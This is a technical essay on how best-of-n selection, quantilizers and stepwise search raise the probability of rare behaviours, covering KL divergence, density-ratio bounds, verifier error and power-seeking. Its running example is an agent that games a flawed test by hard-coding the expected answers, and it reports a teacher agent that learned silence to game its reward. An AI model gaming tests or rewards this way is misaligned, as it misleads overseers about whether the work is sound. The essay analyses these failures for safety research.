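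Tied scores lower the KL divergence because they give the scaffold fewer distinctions to select on. In the booking example, the divergence after 100 draws is about 1.2 nats with sound tests and 2.7 with the flawed test. The number of samples therefore sets only an upper limit on optimization pressure.

The KL divergence is a poor guide to rare harms because it is an average. Suppose a rule returns an ordinary draw 99.9% of the time and otherwise returns one disastrous outcome whose base probability is 1 in a billion. The disaster becomes a million times as likely, but the KL divergence is only about 0.013 nats. Best-of-n could not do this with a modest n, but the example shows why a small KL divergence does not by itself guarantee safety.

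Aminian and colleagues also use the KL divergence to bound how much selection can raise average true quality. If true quality runs from 0 to R, the rise is at most R√(KL/2). The same bound applies to the rise in the average of a hidden harm measured on that scale. The bound is informative only for n below 20, and at n = 100 it is 1.34R, which is more than the whole scale.

A quantilizer with q = 1/100 has the same largest density ratio as best-of-100, which is 100. Its KL divergence is higher, at ln 100 or 4.6 nats, and its pick outscores 99.5% of the base distribution on average, against 99.0% for best-of-100. A quantilizer with a q of about 0.02 matches the average rank of best-of-100, and its largest density ratio is only about 50. For the same average rank, best-of-100 can therefore do about twice as much hidden harm in the worst case.

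### When extra samples add error

The limits so far hold for any verifier. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) analyses the case where the verifier is known to be nearly right about ordinary outputs. The verifier's error, ε, is the probability that the proxy score and true quality disagree about which of two responses drawn from the base policy is better, with a tie counting as half a disagreement. If they disagree on one pair in a thousand, ε is 0.001.

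The verifier may be much less accurate on the responses it selects. Best-of-N makes any response at most N times as likely, so a disagreement that affects a fraction ε of ordinary pairs can affect up to Nε of the pairs that include a selected response. For ε = 0.001, this upper bound is 1% at N = 10, 10% at N = 100, and 100% at N = 1,000, where it no longer limits the disagreement.

Their first theorem compares best-of-N with any target policy π*. It measures performance by win rate, the probability that a response beats a fresh draw from the base policy. Up to a constant factor, the shortfall of best-of-N is at most

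$$N\varepsilon \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \;+\; \mathcal{E}_{N/\ln(1/\varepsilon)}(\pi^*)$$

The first term is the effect of over-optimization, and it grows with N. The second is the loss from drawing too few samples. For any M, 𝓔_M(π*) is the part of the target policy's probability that lies above M times the base probability. If the target always returns an honest repair to the booking bug, the density ratio is 1/0.3, or about 3.3, so 𝓔_M is zero once M reaches that value. A target that relies on very rare outputs needs a much larger M, and so more samples.

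A second theorem shows that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal by this standard, because any selection rule that works from samples and proxy scores has a shortfall nearly as large as best-of-N's in some cases. But the best N depends on ε and on the target, and a developer may know neither.

#### A quantilizer by another name

Sriraman and Block then modify best-of-N so that a large N does no harm. They look for the policy that maximizes the expected proxy score minus a penalty of R times 𝓔_M, where R is the maximum possible score. Each unit of probability above M times a response's base probability adds R to the penalty, and no response scores more than R, so exceeding this limit never improves the objective. Below the limit there is no penalty. The best policy therefore gives the highest-scoring responses M times their base probability until the probabilities sum to one.

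Sriraman and Block prove that the solution is to sample from the base policy on condition that the proxy score is in the top 1/M, which is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. They do not cite Taylor, and they started from a question about statistical efficiency rather than from hidden costs, as Taylor did. Carey notes that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch had already rediscovered the rule in 2017, in work on planning with a learned model of the environment.

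To approximate the rule, a scaffold draws N responses and returns one at random from the top N/M. The shortfall from the target policy is then at most, up to a constant,

$$\mathcal{E}_M(\pi^*) + M\varepsilon + \frac{1}{N}$$

Drawing more samples now only shrinks the last term, and M alone controls the effect of verifier error. With N = 1,000 and M = 10 on the flawed booking tests, the top 100 patches contain about 10 cheats and 90 honest repairs, so the scaffold returns a cheat about 10% of the time, while best-of-1,000 would return one almost every time. Someone still has to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual method wherever developers can tune N. Their paper has proofs but no experiments.

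#### What a win rate leaves out

The results assume one fixed prompt, independent draws, bounded scores and a target policy that returns only outputs the base policy can produce. Sriraman and Block extend them to win rates against another opponent, such as a stronger model, provided the opponent is at most L times as likely as the base policy to produce any given response. The error terms then grow by a factor of L, and the last term of the modified rule shrinks more slowly, as √(M/N).

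The most important assumption for safety is the use of win rate, which ignores how bad a losing output is. If a patch that deletes the customer database and a patch with slightly clumsy code each lose one comparison to an ordinary sample, the two losses count the same. An outcome that occurs once in 10,000 runs can change the win rate by at most 1 in 10,000, no matter how much damage it does.

Sriraman and Block acknowledge this difference. Huang and colleagues had earlier found best-of-N suboptimal for expected true quality, using examples with large differences on rare outputs. Such outputs barely affect a win rate, which is why best-of-N does well under the new standard. Sriraman and Block also prove that a small ε puts no general limit on the loss of expected true quality. Their argument for best-of-N is reasonable when choosing between two acceptable chat replies. For agents that can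 cause rare and serious damage, Taylor's guarantee is more relevant because it accounts for how severe the damage is.

### Benefits that the proxy misses

Taylor's proof assumes that hidden costs are never negative, so an outcome may be much worse than its proxy score suggests but not better. Carey's theorems show how much the result depends on this assumption.

If hidden benefits exist but never exceed some amount c, the guarantee survives in a weaker form:

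$$\mathbb{E}_Q[U] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{(1-q)\,c}{q}$$

The extra term is needed because hidden benefits may offset some of the hidden losses in the base policy's average, and selection can remove the benefits while keeping the losses. In the earlier example with evenly spread scores, allowing hidden benefits of up to 5 points lowers the guarantee at q = 0.2 from 80 to 60.

If hidden benefits have no limit, the quantilizer has no guarantee. Suppose that 1% of the base policy's patches for the booking bug fail the tests but close a serious security hole, which gives a hidden benefit of B. Suppose also that the 1% of patches that cheat do hidden harm of B. The two cancel, so the base policy's average hidden loss is zero. With the flawed test, a 0.1-quantilizer returns a cheating patch 10% of the time and never returns the security fix. Its average hidden loss is therefore B/10, and B can be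 arbitrarily large. Carey proves that the same construction works against every rule except exact imitation of the base distribution.

In the remaining case, hidden benefits have no limit but no outcome hides a loss greater than c. Always taking the highest-scoring outcome then guarantees the maximum proxy score minus c, and imitating the base policy guarantees its average score minus k. No quantilizer between these two extremes can guarantee more than the better of them.

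Taylor's assumption is fairly plausible for a single bug fix, because a patch can do a lot of unnoticed damage but only limited unnoticed good. It is harder to defend for an agent with a broad, long-running task, whose ordinary actions may have large unmeasured effects, both good and bad.

### Quantilizers on three control tasks

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with human demonstrations. Each task had a proxy score that a learning system could exploit. The optimizer was a reinforcement learning agent trained on the proxy. The imitator was a neural network trained to copy all the demonstrations, and each quantilizer was a similar network trained to copy only those in the top fraction q by proxy score. The reported results cover q from 0.5 to 0.01.

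| Task | Proxy score | True quality | What the optimizer did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car (901 demonstrations) | How far right the car is at each step | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper (3,835 demonstrations) | Average forward lean at the ankle | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, little different at larger q |
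| Video Pinball (380 demonstrations) | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball there | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers had higher true quality than the optimizer in all three tasks, but only one clearly beat imitation, and that was in Hopper. The paper's claim in its abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is more favourable than these results.

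The theory was also a poor predictor of where quantilizers would work. Video Pinball is the only task that meets the condition for Taylor's guarantee, since the penalty can only lower the score. Yet the quantilizers did better in Hopper, which doesn't meet it. According to Carey, they succeeded there because the demonstrations with more forward lean were also better demonstrations, so the network had better examples to copy. In Video Pinball, lowering q didn't clearly raise even the proxy score, so we can learn little from that experiment about the trade-off between proxy score and hidden cost.

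These networks only approximate a quantilizer, because they learned from a limited sample of demonstrations and copied the selected ones imperfectly. A scaffold that selects among a language model's outputs avoids the copying error because it returns one of the actual samples. The experiments are therefore weak evidence, in either direction, about search by language model agents. They do show that selecting from the top of a human distribution can be worse than copying all of it, even when the proxy looks sensible.

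### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with a short output?

Specifying one item in a list of 100 takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits. One objection to quantilizers is that, by the same reasoning, a q-quantilizer is equivalent to a perfect optimizer whose output is limited to log₂(1/q) bits, plus a constant. Quantilizing would then add no real safety, because even a short message from a powerful optimizer could be dangerous.

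The argument has two halves. First, a fixed pseudo-random generator can produce a long list of strategies sampled from the base distribution. About one in every 1/q of them is in the top fraction q, so an index of roughly log₂(1/q) bits is enough to identify one. An optimizer with that many bits can therefore score as well as the quantilizer. Second, log₂(1/q) bits can specify only about 1/q outputs. If the base distribution gives each of them a probability of about q, a quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q must do at least as well as the best of them.

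The second half depends heavily on the base distribution. A short computer program might describe a strategy that no person would try, with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ under a model of human behaviour. The optimizer could choose that strategy with a 20-bit output. A quantilizer with q of about one in a million, which also corresponds to 20 bits, would return it with a probability of at most 10⁻²⁴.

The first half is correct, but it establishes only that the proxy scores match, whereas the quantilizer's guarantee is about hidden costs. If the optimizer's output has to be an index into a list of 2ᵇ samples from the base policy, the procedure is best-of-n with n = 2ᵇ, and its density ratio is at most 2ᵇ. Limiting bits is then a real safeguard, because every item on the list came from the base policy. The objection succeeds against an optimizer that can use its bits to describe anything. A few bits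 are also enough to pick out a disaster if the base distribution contains one that isn't very rare. For example, 6.6 bits of selection can pick out a harm with a base probability of 1%.

### Costs with no upper limit

Taylor's bound can also fail if the hidden costs are unlimited. It allows any single outcome to be arbitrarily bad, but it equals the base policy's average cost multiplied by 1/q. If the base policy has a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophe to which someone assigns infinite cost, that average is infinite and the bound sets no limit.

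The limit on probability still holds in that case. At q = 0.01, the probability of a catastrophe could rise from one in a billion to at most one in ten million, and this limit applies without anyone having to quantify how bad the catastrophe would be. A developer could set an acceptable probability for a class of outcomes and then calculate the largest n or smallest q that stays within it.

That requires a figure for the base probability, which is hard to get for rare events. To be 95% confident that a harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 100,000 runs, a developer needs about 300,000 runs with no instances of it, and a reliable way to recognise one. Best-of-100 would then keep the probability below 1 in 1,000. If the developer has checked only 3,000 runs and found no instances, it can conclude only that the base probability is below 1 in 1,000 and the probability after selection is below 1 in 10.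 Probability limits therefore answer the objection in principle, but for very rare harms developers will usually have to assume the base probability.

A ceiling on density ratios does not address Carey's case of unlimited hidden benefits, because it does not prevent selection from making an enormously valuable action less likely.

### Do quantilizers seek power?

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that many kinds of decision-maker, including quantilizers and a version of best-of-n, tend to keep their options open. In one example, a Pac-Man player can go left and be killed by a ghost, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death has the highest value in two of them, and one of the fruits has it in the other four. A player who maximizes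 value therefore stays alive under most assignments, because survival leads to more outcomes.

In general, if one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, at least n times as many rearrangements of the values favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Turner and Tadepalli call an action power-seeking if it leads to states from which an agent can achieve a wide range of goals. They call a decision-maker retargetable if changing its goal can redirect it from the smaller set to the larger one. The result covers agents that maximize value, as well as those that minimize it, accept anything above a threshold, or favour better outcomes only probabilistically.

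However, the proof for quantilizers and the result for best-of-n both assume a uniform base distribution, in which every available outcome is equally likely before selection. A human-like base distribution is far from uniform.

Changing the base distribution in the Pac-Man example is enough to remove the tendency. Suppose the base policy runs into the ghost 98% of the time and gets each of the two fruits 1% of the time. A 0.5-quantilizer can at most double the fruits' combined probability of 2%, so it runs into the ghost at least 96% of the time under all six assignments of values, even when death has the lowest value.

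The tendency returns when selection is strong enough. With the same base policy and q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks a fruit whenever one has the highest value, so it survives in four cases out of six, as a maximizer does. The permitted density ratio is then 100, enough to turn a 1% outcome into a certainty.

MIRI argues that a quantilizer will rarely seize resources or hand control to a maximizer if those actions are very unlikely under the base distribution. How rarely depends on how unlikely they are and how strong the selection is. If an agent gives itself extra permissions in 1 run in 10,000 without selection, best-of-100 can raise that to at most 1 in 100, whatever the verifier's goal. If it does so in 1 run in 50, best-of-100 could raise that to about 87% of runs.

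## What repeated selection can do: the mathematics of choosing at every step

Choosing the best of n finished attempts makes any outcome at most n times as likely as it is under the base policy. When an agent picks the best of five commands at each of ten steps, each choice can make a command up to five times as likely. These factors multiply, so a course of action can become up to 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, times as likely.

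### How the factors multiply

The bound follows from the limit on a single selection by an elementary calculation, and is not a published theorem. It requires three assumptions. First, at each step, the scaffold draws b candidate actions independently from the base policy, given the history so far, and keeps one. Second, the rejected candidates leave no trace in the environment or in the text the model later reads. Third, the environment responds to the kept action as it would in an ordinary run.

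One selection among b draws makes any action at most b times as likely. In the formula for a trajectory's probability, the environment's factors are the same with and without selection, so they cancel:

$$\frac{P_{\text{sel}}(\xi)}{P(\xi)} = \prod_{i=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{sel}}(a_i \mid h_i)}{\pi(a_i \mid h_i)} \le b^{T}$$

Here T is the number of steps, and a candidate's written reasoning counts as part of the action. Like the limit on a single selection, this limit holds for any class of trajectories and any verifier.

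KL divergence adds across steps because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. Each step contributes at most ln b − (b − 1)/b, the bound for a single best-of-b choice, so the total over T steps is at most T times that. With b = 5 and T = 10, the bound is 10 × 0.81, or 8.1 nats.

A KL divergence of 8.1 nats corresponds to a density ratio of about 3,300 for a typical selected trajectory (the geometric mean). This is far below the maximum of 9.8 million, because a trajectory reaches the maximum only if every action in it outscores nearly everything else the base policy might have done at that step.

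### Fifty actions, spent in different ways

Reranking five whole attempts of ten actions each also uses 50 sampled actions, but the density ratio is at most 5 and the KL divergence at most 0.81 nats. Reranking would need about 8,900 whole attempts to allow as much KL divergence as stepwise selection, and 9.8 million to allow the same maximum density ratio.

A scaffold can also select after every few actions. In each row of the table, it draws five candidates at a time and samples 50 actions in total.

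| Actions between selections | Number of selections | Largest density ratio | Largest KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (whole attempts) | 1 | 5 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 2 | 25 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 5 | 3,125 | 4.05 |
| 1 | 10 | 9,765,625 | 8.09 |

Stepwise selection needs a value function to score 50 candidate actions, while reranking needs scores for only five finished attempts. Reranking runs all 50 actions in the environment, but a stepwise scaffold runs only ten if it scores candidates before running them.

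#### Blockwise best-of-n

The KL part of this calculation does have a published counterpart for language models that write text without an environment. In blockwise best-of-n, a method from Mudgal and colleagues, the program draws n continuations of B tokens each, keeps the one with the highest score and continues from there. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that its KL divergence is at most

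$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left\lceil \frac{\text{length}}{B} \right\rceil\right] \times \left(\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}\right)$$

The first factor is the expected number of blocks. The proof splits off the first block, applies the single-selection limit to it, and repeats the argument on the remaining blocks. It works for any scoring rule.

The expected number of blocks is an average over selected outputs rather than ordinary ones, so a verifier that prefers long outputs raises the limit by making the outputs longer. The same could happen with an agent whose value function keeps rewarding it for opening one more file before editing anything.

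*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) gives figures for this limit. Its method selects each block from K candidates and aims to raise the reward on whichever of several objectives is worst served. With blocks of 16 tokens on a standard dataset of conversations, the upper limit on KL divergence rose from 2.9 nats with two candidates to 27.7 nats with sixteen. Dividing these figures by the limit for a single selection implies about 15 blocks per response. Choosing once among sixteen whole responses would have a limit of 1.8 nats. These are all upper limits, because the true divergence of a blockwise method is hard to estimate. Over the same range, the worst-case reward rose from 0.68 to 1.27.

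*CoDe* (2025) applies the same formula to image generators that start from random noise and remove it in T small steps. Selecting among N candidates after every B steps gives a limit of T/B times the single-selection value. If the program starts from a partly noisy image and runs only a fraction of the steps, the limit shrinks in proportion.

#### Is a large ratio bad?

If an agent is only 1.1 times as likely as the model it starts from to make the better choice at each of 100 steps, its density ratio over the whole run can be nearly 14,000, even though it may simply be more careful. Sriraman and Block similarly remark that, for long outputs, a good target policy is unlikely to stay within any fixed ratio of its starting model.

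Stepwise selection may also achieve a good reward for its KL divergence. According to Beirami and colleagues, blockwise selection generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and KL divergence with a tenth as many samples as reranking, because it effectively scores an exponentially large number of complete outputs. The danger is that a developer who switches from reranking to stepwise selection and keeps the same number of samples may allow ten times the KL divergence without noticing.

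### Harms that need several steps

The factor of bᵀ assumes that every step contributes to the outcome. Many harms depend on only a few actions, so the limit for those harms is lower.

If a harm requires k particular rare actions, each with a base probability of p at its own point in the run, whatever the agent did earlier, then its probability under the base policy is pᵏ. Selection can raise each factor to at most bp, so the harm's probability becomes at most (bp)ᵏ, which is bᵏ times as high. The other steps don't add to this increase, because the probabilities of the possible actions at each one still sum to one however the scaffold chooses among them.

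Selection therefore raises the probability of a harm that takes one action, such as a single command that deletes a database, by only a factor of b. The ratio stays at about b even if the agent could issue the command at any of the T steps, because the extra opportunities make the harm more likely with or without selection.

Selection can raise the probability of a harm far more when the harm needs several coordinated steps. Every harm in the table has a total base probability of one in a million. The scaffold selects among five candidates, and the verifier always favours the harmful action when it appears. The figures use the exact probability that at least one of the five candidates is harmful, 1 − (1 − p)⁵, where p is the probability that any given candidate is harmful.

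| Steps the harm needs | Base probability of each step | Probability of the harm after selection | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 in a million | 5 times |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 25 in a million | 25 times |
| 3 | 1 in 100 | 118 in a million | 118 times |
| 6 | 1 in 10 | 0.47% | 4,700 times |
| 20 | about 1 in 2 | 53% | 530,000 times |

In the last row, the base policy takes each step about half the time. No single step would look unusual on its own, yet selection raises the probability of the whole sequence from one in a million to more than one half.

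The booking bug shows the same effect on a smaller scale. An agent might arrive at the cheating patch by reading the test file closely (50% of runs), noting down the expected answers (20% of those) and writing them into the function (10% of those). Multiplying these rates gives the 1% base rate from earlier. If the scaffold uses the flawed test to choose the best of five whole attempts, it returns a cheat 4.9% of the time. If it instead chooses among five candidates at each of the three steps, and its value function always ranks the step towards cheating highest, the rate is 27%.

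Unrelated verifier errors would almost never meet that last condition. A one-step harm requires only one error, but a 20-step harm requires the verifier to score the harmful option highest 20 times in a row. A value function that measures progress towards a high score could easily do this, since every step of a cheat is progress towards passing the tests. Lin and colleagues, for example, trained a value function that labels an action by the best final reward found after it.

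Coordinated harms also start from a lower probability than single-step harms if each step is equally rare. Five steps with a 1% chance each have a combined probability of 1 in 10 billion, and selecting among five candidates at each step raises that to about 3 in 10 million. Needing several steps stops offering protection when each step's probability p is close to 1/b or higher, where b is the number of candidates, because selection can then make each step likely.

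The assumption about earlier history also matters, because an agent may be more willing to edit the tests after several failed repairs. If the value function favours the ordinary steps that lead to those failures, selection on those steps also contributes to the harm, and only the weaker limit of bᵀ holds.

### When the limit is too high, and when it is too low

Selection changes little when an agent's actions are predictable. A sequence of ten actions that each have a base probability of 0.9 occurs in 35% of ordinary runs, so no procedure can make it more than 2.9 times as likely. If an agent runs the tests after 98% of edits and takes a single alternative action after the rest, choosing among five candidates adds only 0.02 nats when the verifier scores running the tests higher, and 0.08 nats when it scores the alternative higher. Even the larger figure is about a tenth of the limit of 0.81.

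Repeated candidates have a similar effect. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, a program keeps the best of n flips of a fair coin, and the KL divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n is. They also prove that the formula is nearly exact when the n samples are very unlikely to contain repeats. The limit is therefore probably close to the true divergence when steps are long written passages that the verifier can tell apart, and well above it when steps are short commands.

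A scaffold that removes duplicates can exceed the limit if b counts only the candidates it compares. In the example with the 98% test run, suppose the scaffold keeps drawing until it has two different candidates. The alternative action is then always on the list, and a verifier that prefers it can raise its probability from 2% to 100%, a factor of 50 from only two candidates. The bound holds if b is the number of draws. Koh and colleagues' web agent draws 20 outputs to find up to five actions, so its limit per step is 20. The real factor for rare actions is lower, because an action must also be among the five most frequent.

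How much of the limit applies to a particular harm depends on how the verifier scores it, and stepwise selection with a good verifier can suppress a harm as strongly as a bad verifier can amplify it. If the scores are unrelated to whether an action is harmful, selection doesn't change how often the chosen action is harmful. If the verifier ranks the harmful action below everything else, then with five candidates a 1% chance falls to 1 in 10 billion, because all five would have to be harmful. Between these cases, the rank calculation for best-of-n applies at each step. With five candidates, an action becomes less likely if it outscores fewer than about two-thirds of the base policy's alternatives.

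### Plans, retries and branches

Similar calculations give limits for the other search procedures. In the table, w is the share of ordinary attempts that the verifier accepts.

| Procedure | Largest density ratio | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Best of n finished attempts | n | One ordinary attempt |
| Up to n independent retries | n, or 1/w if that is smaller | One ordinary attempt |
| Best of n plans, then one run | n | An agent that writes one plan and follows it |
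| Stepwise selection with b draws per step | bᵀ | One ordinary attempt |
| Tree search with b draws per state | bᵈ for a path of depth d | One ordinary attempt |
| Best of n plans, then stepwise selection | n × bᵀ | An agent that writes one plan and follows it |
| Retries with feedback | No limit from the original base distribution | Attempts that include the same feedback |

The tree search limit holds because a tree with b draws from every state contains, on average, at most bᵈ times as many copies of a d-step path as a single run does. The limit assumes that branches don't share notes, so it doesn't cover the version by Zhou and colleagues, in which they do.

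#### Plans

Choosing among n plans can multiply the probability of a behaviour by at most n, however many actions follow, because the agent samples those actions without further selection. Suppose 1% of plans for the booking bug propose editing the tests, and the agent edits them in 90% of runs with such a plan and 0.1% of runs with any other. Without selection, the agent edits the tests in about 1% of runs. If the verifier scores such plans highest and the scaffold chooses the best of ten, this rises to 8.7%.

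The limit applies only when both agents being compared write plans, because writing a plan changes what the model writes next. If the scaffold also searches over the steps within a plan, as the tree-search versions of *PlanGEN* do, the factors multiply over those steps too.

#### Independent retries

A retry loop with no cap on attempts is a quantilizer with q = w, and adding a cap can only lower the density ratio of the patches the loop accepts. Beirami and colleagues show that the KL divergence of the uncapped loop is exactly ln(1/w).

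A developer who logged attempt counts could also estimate the KL divergence without knowing the pass rate. If the loop stops on attempt M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) equals ln(1/w) on average, so the developer could average this sum over many runs. A loop that stops at the first attempt contributes 0, and one that stops at the fourth contributes 1.83.

#### Retries with feedback

An action with a one-in-a-million chance in a fresh attempt might have a 50% chance after a note that suggests it, so no fixed multiple of the original probability limits how likely the action can become.

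A weaker limit still holds. The loop returns one of its attempts, so the probability that it returns a harmful one is at most the sum of each attempt's probability of being harmful, given the notes that attempt receives. If the cheat appears in 1% of first attempts but in 40% of attempts made after a note listing the expected answers, a three-attempt loop returns a cheat at most 81% of the time (1% + 40% + 40%). For three independent attempts without notes, the limit is 3%. A developer who measures the base policy only in fresh attempts would miss this difference.

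#### Branches in the real environment

If the search runs in the real environment, a scaffold that tries five candidates at each of ten steps performs 50 actions instead of ten. Assuming each action is equally risky, the expected number of accidents caused by a single action is about five times as high.

Actions on different branches can also combine. Suppose that each action has a 1% chance of deleting the database and a 1% chance of deleting its backup. A single ten-step run deletes both about 0.8% of the time. If all 50 actions in a search affect the same real system, both are deleted in about 15% of searches. The two deletions can happen on different branches, so a verifier that examines each branch separately could find at most one recoverable mistake in each. Resetting an isolated copy of the system between branches prevents this.

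### Limits on states instead of whole trajectories

A quantilizer can treat a long task as one choice. Carey defines an "action" as a complete policy for the task and sums the proxy score and the true quality over the whole run. The density ratio is then at most 1/q for the entire run. If a scaffold instead applied a 0.1-quantilizer to each of ten actions, the ratio could reach 10¹⁰. The quantilizer's guarantee therefore depends on the unit it selects, as best-of-n's does.

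A probability ratio over whole trajectories can exaggerate the danger of selection. Suppose an agent chooses between two folders at each of ten steps. The base policy picks each folder half the time, and selection always picks the left one. The all-left trajectory becomes 1,024 times as likely, but the agent's share of time in the left folder only doubles. If the hidden harm depends only on the time spent in each folder, it can at most double.

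Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, makes use of this in a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The method finds the policy π that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \eta \, \max_s \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)}$$

R is the reward in each state, σ is the base policy, and Z is the share of time a policy spends in state s, with later steps counting for less. The number η is the largest average hidden penalty that the designer thinks the base policy might incur. The formula gives the policy's guaranteed performance, because an adversary who sets the penalties would put them all on the state whose share of time has grown by the largest factor relative to the base policy.

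The calculation is a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem. Its unknowns are the shares of time the agent spends taking each action in each state. The constraints keep these shares consistent with how states lead to one another, and exclude any state the base policy never reaches. Kosoy proves that a computer can find an exact solution in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem's description.

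This result is useful in small, well-understood environments, but language model agents rarely work in them. The method needs a complete list of states and the probability of every transition. It also assumes that the hidden penalty depends only on the current state. But an agent's next action depends on its whole history, and the harm it does may too. If each history counts as a separate state, the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the run, and the ratio over final states becomes the ratio over trajectories again.

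#### Many routes to the same false reward

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states. In one example, a household robot stands in the shower because water short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. They prove that if the errors can take any form, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

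They then limit the errors to a small number of states and have the agent visit every state, choose one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stay there. If at most 0.1% of states have false rewards, the best threshold is about 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. They assume that high true rewards are common, so at least 3.2% of states reach the threshold, and at most about one in 32 of those states has a false reward. The agent then loses at most about 6% of the maximum reward, whereas agents that always chose the highest estimate could lose nearly all of it.

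The result depends on the agent being able to stay in a good state, but in most tasks it has to keep moving. Everitt and colleagues explain that choosing at random among high-scoring policies does not solve this, because many routes can lead through the same false state, and most of the high-scoring policies may then use it. Their solution requires the policies to get their reward from separate sets of states, and makes the agent more likely to pick a policy that gets reward from many states. They describe it as unsuitable for practical use because it needs too much data and computation.

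A search over a language model's outputs can have the same problem. Fifty patches may differ in every command and still all pass by exploiting one faulty test, so variety among the candidates is weak evidence that they passed legitimately. The density ratio gives more protection here than an equal choice among policies, because it applies to the combined probability of all the routes to the exploit. If the base policy uses the faulty test in 1 run in 10,000 by any route, choosing among 50 whole attempts can raise that to at most 1 in 200. This protection depends on the base policy rarely using the faulty test, which random choice alone does not ensure.

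### Why closeness to an imitator may not mean closeness to people

The limits so far apply to an agent's distance from the base policy. An agent can be close to a base policy that imitates people very well without behaving much like people.

Part of the reason is that KL divergence depends on direction. Training an imitator on human behaviour lowers the divergence of people from the imitator, so the imitator gives a reasonable probability to whatever people do. Safety requires a low divergence of the agent from people, which means that the agent rarely does what people would not do.

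Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent can be far from human behaviour even when it is close to an imitator and people are close to that imitator too. For example, programmers might never delete a failing test, while the imitator and an identical agent each delete one once in every 1,000 runs. People's divergence from the imitator is then only 0.001 nats, but the agent's divergence from people is infinite because it sometimes does something they never do. Selection can then make the agent delete tests more often.

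#### The cost of switching to a new strategy

Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which gives some weight to every computable explanation of human behaviour and more to those with shorter programs. For any explanation, there is a variant that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, and then predicts whatever actions would earn the highest possible score. No past data can distinguish the two, because the event has never happened.

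The variant's program is slightly longer because it must also describe the event, the scoring rule and a search procedure. If this takes Δ extra bits, the variant has at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight. The imitator therefore assigns at least that probability to a sudden change from human behaviour to optimization. An agent that makes the change incurs about Δ bits of KL divergence when it switches, and almost none afterwards.

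New situations keep arising, and some are easy to describe, so more training data raises this quantity extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The switch takes the same number of bits however long the run is, which makes it a particular concern for long runs with stepwise selection. A program for a search procedure might well take hundreds of bits, far more than the 8.1 nats (about 12 bits) allowed in the ten-step example. But with five candidates per step, the limit for a 500-step run is 405 nats (about 584 bits).

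The theorem proves only that a dangerous policy exists within the limit. Training can adjust a model's weights gradually towards such a policy, but a scaffold can select only from what the model proposes. If the switch has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing as a single action, five candidates will almost never include it. But if the agent can make the switch through several moderately unlikely steps, stepwise selection could assemble it, as it could with the coordinated harms above.

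#### An experiment with a silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument by training an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The purely predictive version of the language model Mixtral wrote the student's replies and also served as the imitator. The agent received a higher reward when a separate program rated the student's reply as more positive. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens, and the agent had a fixed allowance of either 10 or 20 nats of KL divergence for the whole conversation.

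With 20 nats of divergence, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. Most of the divergence occurred in the first few exchanges, after which the imitator predicted more silence. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it moved towards the same behaviour with moderate success.

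A language model judge preferred the untrained imitator's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons, and to the 10-nat agent's in 85%. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, a 10-nat allowance lets the agent adopt a behaviour that the imitator shows once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers repeatedly answer with silence even that often, so the agent was probably more than 10 nats from the people whose text the imitator learned from.

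They also lengthened the conversations while keeping the total divergence allowed the same, which lowered the average per token. Silence was about as common as before with a total of 10 nats, and more common with 20. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence instead of the average per token. By that standard, the 8.1 nats that stepwise selection can reach in ten steps is not obviously small.

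The comparison is limited because training produced a policy that used its KL limit efficiently, while a scaffold's divergence depends on how its verifier ranks each set of candidates. Much of that divergence may be harmless. Silence was also a simple habit that happened to score well, so the experiment didn't test the claim that the highest-scoring policies tend to be simple. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that their theorem concerns an unrealistic ideal learner. The experiment is good evidence that a KL limit of 10 or 20 nats can permit behaviour unlike the demonstrators', but weaker evidence that search will find it.

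#### An imitator that asks for help

If the base policy gives an action zero probability, no policy with a finite KL divergence from it can take that action. Cohen and colleagues want to keep this advantage, which total variation distance, another common measure, doesn't have. Under a total variation limit of 1%, an agent can shift about 1% of its probability to the highest-scoring action, even if a perfect imitation of people would never take it.

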